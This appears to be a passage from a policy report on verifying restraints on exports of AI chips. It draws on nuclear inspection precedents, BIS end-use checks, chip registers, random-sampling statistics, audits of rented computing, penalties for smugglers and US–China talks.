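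The Security Council also created a Special Commission to rid Iraq of its other banned weapons, and this restraint was compulsory too. The commission put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to watch for forbidden tests without keeping people there. The cameras worked only as long as Iraq tolerated them. During a dispute in late 1997, the chief inspector complained that Iraqis had covered lenses and moved equipment out of view.

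In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening devices in the relay stations that transmitted pictures from inspectors' cameras in Iraq. If the reports were true, Iraq's fear of spying was justified, and the owner of a data centre would have good reason to ask whether an inspector's camera could also be used for spying.

### End-use checks by BIS

BIS already has legal authority to inspect exported goods, and it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before the goods left. Officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, so the number for AI chips must have been much smaller.

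According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, a check begins when the embassy, or sometimes the host government, writes to the company and identifies the transactions it wants to ask about. An officer then visits and examines the goods and records. The letter helps the company find its papers, but it also gives a dishonest company time to prepare, as Company-1 allegedly did with its replica servers.

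BIS can also penalise a company it has been unable to check by putting it on the Unverified List, which removes the company's access to licence exceptions. If the host government is blocking the check and doesn't allow it within 60 days of the listing, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the Entity List. A voluntary restraint could copy this through sales contracts that set a deadline for allowing a check and end supply if the deadline is missed.

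In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that the government had asked for 370 more enforcement positions and for $301 million a year, up from $122 million.

Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short of resources, and suggest that it accredit private auditors. No such system exists yet. It would matter a lot who chooses the auditors, since prosecutors say one of the Super Micro defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS, or whatever body ran a voluntary restraint, should assign auditors itself and pay them from a common fund.

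### Counting chips from the factory outward

Without help from the buyer's government, a verifier would have to start at the factory, where the number of chips is known, and track the chips from there to find any that go missing.

#### Defining the limited item

The parties would first need a common definition of a restricted chip. A published list based on TPP, memory speed and the speed of links between chips would avoid the kind of dispute China and the United States had over the M-11 missile. The definition should cover what the hardware can do, regardless of its factory settings.

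The restraint would also need regular updates, preferably decided by a large majority vote to avoid deadlocks like those in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Baker and colleagues warn that even a precise technical limit may fail to serve its purpose. For example, a limit on chips above a certain computing power becomes less useful if better software lets weaker chips do the same work.

#### Declaring factory output

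Each foundry, memory maker and packaging firm would then declare what it had made and for whom, and their figures should agree. An H200 contains one processor die and six stacks of memory. If a foundry declares 100,000 good H200 dies, and the packaging firm reports 94,000 finished chips and 3,000 rejects, 3,000 dies are unexplained. If the memory maker delivered enough stacks for 100,000 chips, someone may have assembled the other 3,000 and left them out of the count.

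Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and face the same problem with errors. If normal losses vary by 1% of output, a firm that packages a million chips a year could hide 10,000 without arousing suspicion. That is about 13 times the number of H100s that triggers BIS's limit on rented computing. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by counting the rejects before the firm destroys them.

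The sum would not have caught the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, because nobody had hidden them. The declarations would therefore have to name each designer's owners, and inspectors would have to check some of those names.

#### Registering chips and their owners

A register would list every chip that passed its tests, with its serial number, public key, TPP, owner, ultimate parent company and site. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry run by BIS, which would ideally include chips that foreign companies re-export, though they doubt that every government would cooperate. In a restraint among several governments, a joint office would be better placed to keep the register, because otherwise the United States would hold every government's records without being accountable to anyone for its own.

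The November 2026 rule added some monthly reports but ended the inventory logs that pre-approved data centres had to keep.

#### Checking each transfer

The register should count a sold chip against the seller until someone confirms that it is at the buyer's site. A seller with too many unconfirmed chips would receive no more chips. This would give resellers a reason to care where their goods went, and it would have mattered with Company-1, whose suppliers kept delivering servers while earlier ones disappeared.

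Sellers would also screen new owners against government lists and company records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend automated screening services, but an outdated database can miss a well-hidden owner. They rate document checks as weak because a smuggler can forge a bill of lading. But the smuggler would have to match the entries that the packaging firm, the carrier and the previous owner had already made.

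### What random checks can find

Inspectors could not check every chip, but a small random sample can reveal whether a substantial share is missing. If 5% of registered chips are missing, each chip picked at random from the register has a 95% chance of being present, so the chance that all of n picks are present is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 picks, this falls to just under 5%, so the inspector has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. The result is almost the same whether the register contains 100,000 chips or ten million.

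| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, while Nvidia puts diversion below 0.5%. If there were a complete register of chips and the same shares of them were missing, between about 100 and a little over 600 random checks would probably reveal it. BIS made 1,786 checks after shipment in one year, but it has no register to sample from, which seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of checks.

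The calculation assumes that inspectors choose chips from the whole register. Suppose 20 companies own equal numbers of chips, and one of them has sold its entire stock, so that 5% of the total is missing. Inspectors who save on travel by checking 59 chips at one company have only a 5% chance of choosing the one that sold its chips. They would have to visit 19 of the 20 companies to reach 95%.

Replicas are a worse problem, because if one fools the inspector half the time, the inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59, and if it always does, no number is enough. Inspectors therefore have to test that the chips work, either by requesting attestation from newer chips or by timing older ones on a demanding calculation.

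A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. If 0.45% of chips are replaced each year, the rate mentioned earlier, and owners take a month to report a failure, about 0.04% of registered chips would be broken and gone but not yet reported at any time. A sample of 59 chips would seldom include one, but a sample of 2,995 probably would. Inspectors should therefore ask the owner about a single missing chip before any penalty is imposed.

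### Visits, video and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of checking that a chip is where it should be, and rate them by judgment rather than by testing.

| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High, mainly staff and travel | High | High | Owners can stage a scene if they have notice |
| Fixed cameras | Lower once installed | Mostly during installation | Medium | A false video feed |
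| Guided video tour | Low | Moderate | Medium | A false video feed, though harder to produce |
| Random return of a chip | Low for the inspector | Moderate | High | The chip may travel back before the deadline |

On-site visits produce the best evidence if the inspector can open servers and switch them on. But one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them.

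Video is cheaper, but software can now generate convincing live footage of a data centre. To make faking harder, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to sign its footage and be in view of another camera. On a guided tour, an employee carries the camera and the auditor makes requests that nobody could have rehearsed, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

In a random return, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a chip with a given serial number to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff there check that it is genuine and send it back. This spares both the owner and the inspector a site visit, though the embassy needs secure storage and people who can recognise a fake.

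The high rating looks generous. Shenzhen is only about four hours by air from Singapore, so a smuggler with a cooperative customer could bring one chip back within a day. A shorter deadline would help, as would requiring a known courier company to collect the chip. Returns should work better against a reseller who has already sold the chips to strangers and can't get them back.

The burden on honest owners would be modest. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, losing one for a week costs about $500, and losing a sample of 299 chips costs about $150,000. Removing one chip might idle all eight in its server, which would raise the total to $1.2 million. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. In some newer systems, several chips share a board, so the owner might have to send the whole board.

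A sensible verifier would probably use location checks continuously, returns for the random sample, and visits where something looked wrong.

### Checking rented computing

To find out who uses the registered chips, an auditor would need the provider's billing records and its logs of which customer had which chips. Avellar and Grunewald would add up each customer's use with a simple formula:

operations = peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips.

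A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days and uses 40% of their peak speed performs about 6 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations. The provider would report such totals twice a year, and an auditor could compare them with the provider's billed hours and electricity use.

Customers can avoid a limit by splitting their work among providers. Several members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, said that if a job could run on ten separate clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). That would reduce BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP to about 76 H100s, low enough to cover many universities and startups.

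Providers could instead share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud. But to link several accounts to one hidden user, they might have to compare payment details and usage patterns, which would expose a lot about lawful customers. Other members of the group thought a well-chosen threshold would still affect only the biggest and most expensive clusters.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a physical limit that would not require anyone to read a customer's code. The operator would group chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could run a finished model and send out its answers, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. The operator could then serve a Chinese company's users without helping the company train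 its next model. An inspector would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

### Settling disputes and imposing penalties

The IAEA looks for violations and reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, but does not punish them itself. This keeps inspectors out of politics, though it can also mean that violations have few consequences. In 1992 IAEA measurements suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused access to two suspicious sites, and in 1993 the agency reported it to the Council, which only called on it to comply. North Korea went on to build a bomb, even though the restraint was compulsory and the inspectors had reported the problem.

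Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier respond to unclear evidence in increasingly severe steps. It would ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer inspection, and only then seek a pause in the cluster's operation or a partial penalty. For chips, each step would need a deadline measured in days, because servers worth $510 million allegedly left for China in about three weeks.

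It may also be unclear who is to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues would require cloud providers and host governments to report violations they discover. A government could show good faith by reporting a smuggler, but would come under suspicion if it stayed silent about a large scheme.

Penalties are the hardest part for a voluntary restraint. In the earlier example, a reseller gained 50 by diverting chips worth 100 and, if caught afterwards, could start again under a new name for 10. If the reseller also had to put up a deposit of 200 and lost it when the chips were found missing, getting caught would cost 210. Diversion would then pay only if the chance of getting caught was below 50/210, or about 24%. Random checks could easily catch the reseller more often than that.

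OBON, which bought about $2.5 billion of servers, would have needed a $5 billion deposit. Few startups could raise that much, so suppliers might have to accept smaller first orders. A large cloud company needs no deposit because it already stands to lose its supply of the next generation of chips.

### What is ready and what needs research

Much of this verification needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Avellar and Grunewald think each of their methods could be in place within about a year. But both papers are proposals, and nobody has run such a system for AI chips.

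Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three of them rely on people:

- **Whistleblower programmes** would give staff a safe way to report violations, with rewards and regular meetings with inspectors.
- **Interviews** might expose contradictions between employees' accounts.
- **National intelligence** needs no cooperation from the country under inspection.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Such programmes might be particularly useful in factories. One person with manufacturing experience told the researchers that many employees would normally know about a change to the design of an existing chip.

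The other three rely on equipment. Security features in a chip could record what it does, devices on the network could sample the data passing between chips, and sensors could show whether a cluster's power use matches the work its owner declares. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Makers usually can't repair such flaws after production, and replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

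In 2024 Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one design, a secure processor that owners could add to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed network devices and tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved problems.

An export restraint requires less verification than these papers try to provide. They mostly cover how governments could verify what kind of AI a country is developing, which means examining its models, data and code. To enforce an export restraint, a verifier mainly has to know where the chips are and who is using them. The methods that are ready now are best suited to locating chips and, where providers open their records, to identifying who is using the chips.

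### Routes that stay open

A cheater will use the least risky route, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification system as about as strong as its weakest part.

| Route | Measure against it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers divert new chips | Register, transfer checks and random inspection | Chips that leave before the first check |
| Owners show replicas | Making each sampled chip sign or calculate | Chips whose keys someone has stolen |
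| A foundry supplies a front company | Declarations of designers and owners | Foundries outside the restraint |
| A factory hides chips as scrap | Comparing dies, memory and finished chips | Amounts within the normal error |
| Restricted companies rent chips | Audits and shared customer records | Providers outside the restraint, and small rentals |
| A designer licenses its technology | Approval before any transfer | Designs it has already handed over |
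| An undeclared factory makes chips | Toolmakers' sales records, satellites and informants | Machines already sold |
| Owners keep chips bought before the register | Registration of existing chips | Owners with something to hide |

Secret factories are the most serious gap, because every check begins with declared output. A plant that makes advanced chips is hard to hide completely, because it needs hundreds of specialised machines, a lot of power and regular maintenance, and the people who provide these might talk. But Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion tools in 2024 alone, and a register of Western chips would not show what they make with them. Much of that production is not secret and lies outside the restraint, so it could undermine the restraint's purpose without anybody breaking a promise.

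Chips sold before the register began are a more temporary problem. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps trace the owners and locations of many existing chips. Suppliers could encourage registration by repairing only registered chips, but buyers of smuggled chips already manage without the manufacturer's help, so they would probably not register.

Today's chips will matter less as newer ones replace them. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up an eighth of the total after three years. But better algorithms let an old chip do more.

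### Why governments might refuse

Coe and Vaynman showed with a model that inspection can reveal too much. A chip register would contain Nvidia's customer list, and a foundry's declarations would reveal to rivals how many of its chips fail. An independent office could keep these records and release only the discrepancies. Baker and colleagues consider data on who owns chips much less sensitive than data on what the chips are doing. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

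Military sites are harder to verify, because a government that could declare any building military could hide any number of chips there. Under an export restraint, suppliers can simply refuse to sell to places they can't inspect, though they would lose some sales to friendly armed forces. In an agreement between rivals, each side could let inspectors count the chips entering a military site without letting the inspectors inside, but they would miss any chips brought in through another entrance.

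Unequal burdens may cause the most resentment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts American-owned companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil from the licence that local companies need, and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with a lower standing in the American export system. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, where the licence requirement exempts only transactions among pre-approved companies. American data centres face no comparable inspection, so Malaysia could reasonably object to a company in Johor having to send its chips to an embassy.

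Nuclear diplomacy offers a partial answer to the complaint that inspections are one-sided. In the 1960s West Germany and other countries without nuclear weapons objected that inspections under the proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their industries but not American ones. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open civilian nuclear plants in the United States to the IAEA as well. Those inspections had little security value, since the United States already had the bomb, but they made the treaty easier for other countries to accept. American cloud companies could similarly put their chips in the register and accept the same random checks. These checks would also be useful for security, since Chinese companies can rent chips in the United States.

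Buyers would also want something in return, such as faster deliveries or fewer licences. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China could then get more chips by admitting inspectors. The H200 licences already require buyers to identify remote users and prevent resale, but Tang and Tran think these conditions are very hard to enforce inside China. They also warn that closer monitoring gives a country more reason to build its own chips. Suppliers therefore have the most bargaining power now, while Chinese production is small.

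### The US–China dialogue

Hardware has come up in talks between the US and China mainly as a Chinese complaint. When American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, the Chinese delegation quickly turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap." In November 2024 the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but this was a political promise with no known inspection.

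The US-China AI dialogue that began after the September 2026 summit deals with accidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on plans for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents and compare ways of testing models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these commitments would limit chips or let anyone count them.

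The rule on rented computing took effect on the day of that meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the dispute over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new restrictions among the threats to better relations. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

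An incident channel might still build some of the habits needed for inspection. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that both would then need technical staff and an agreed threshold for notifying each other. A chip register would require much the same arrangements. But McGuire, the former US official who studied Huawei's output, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows.
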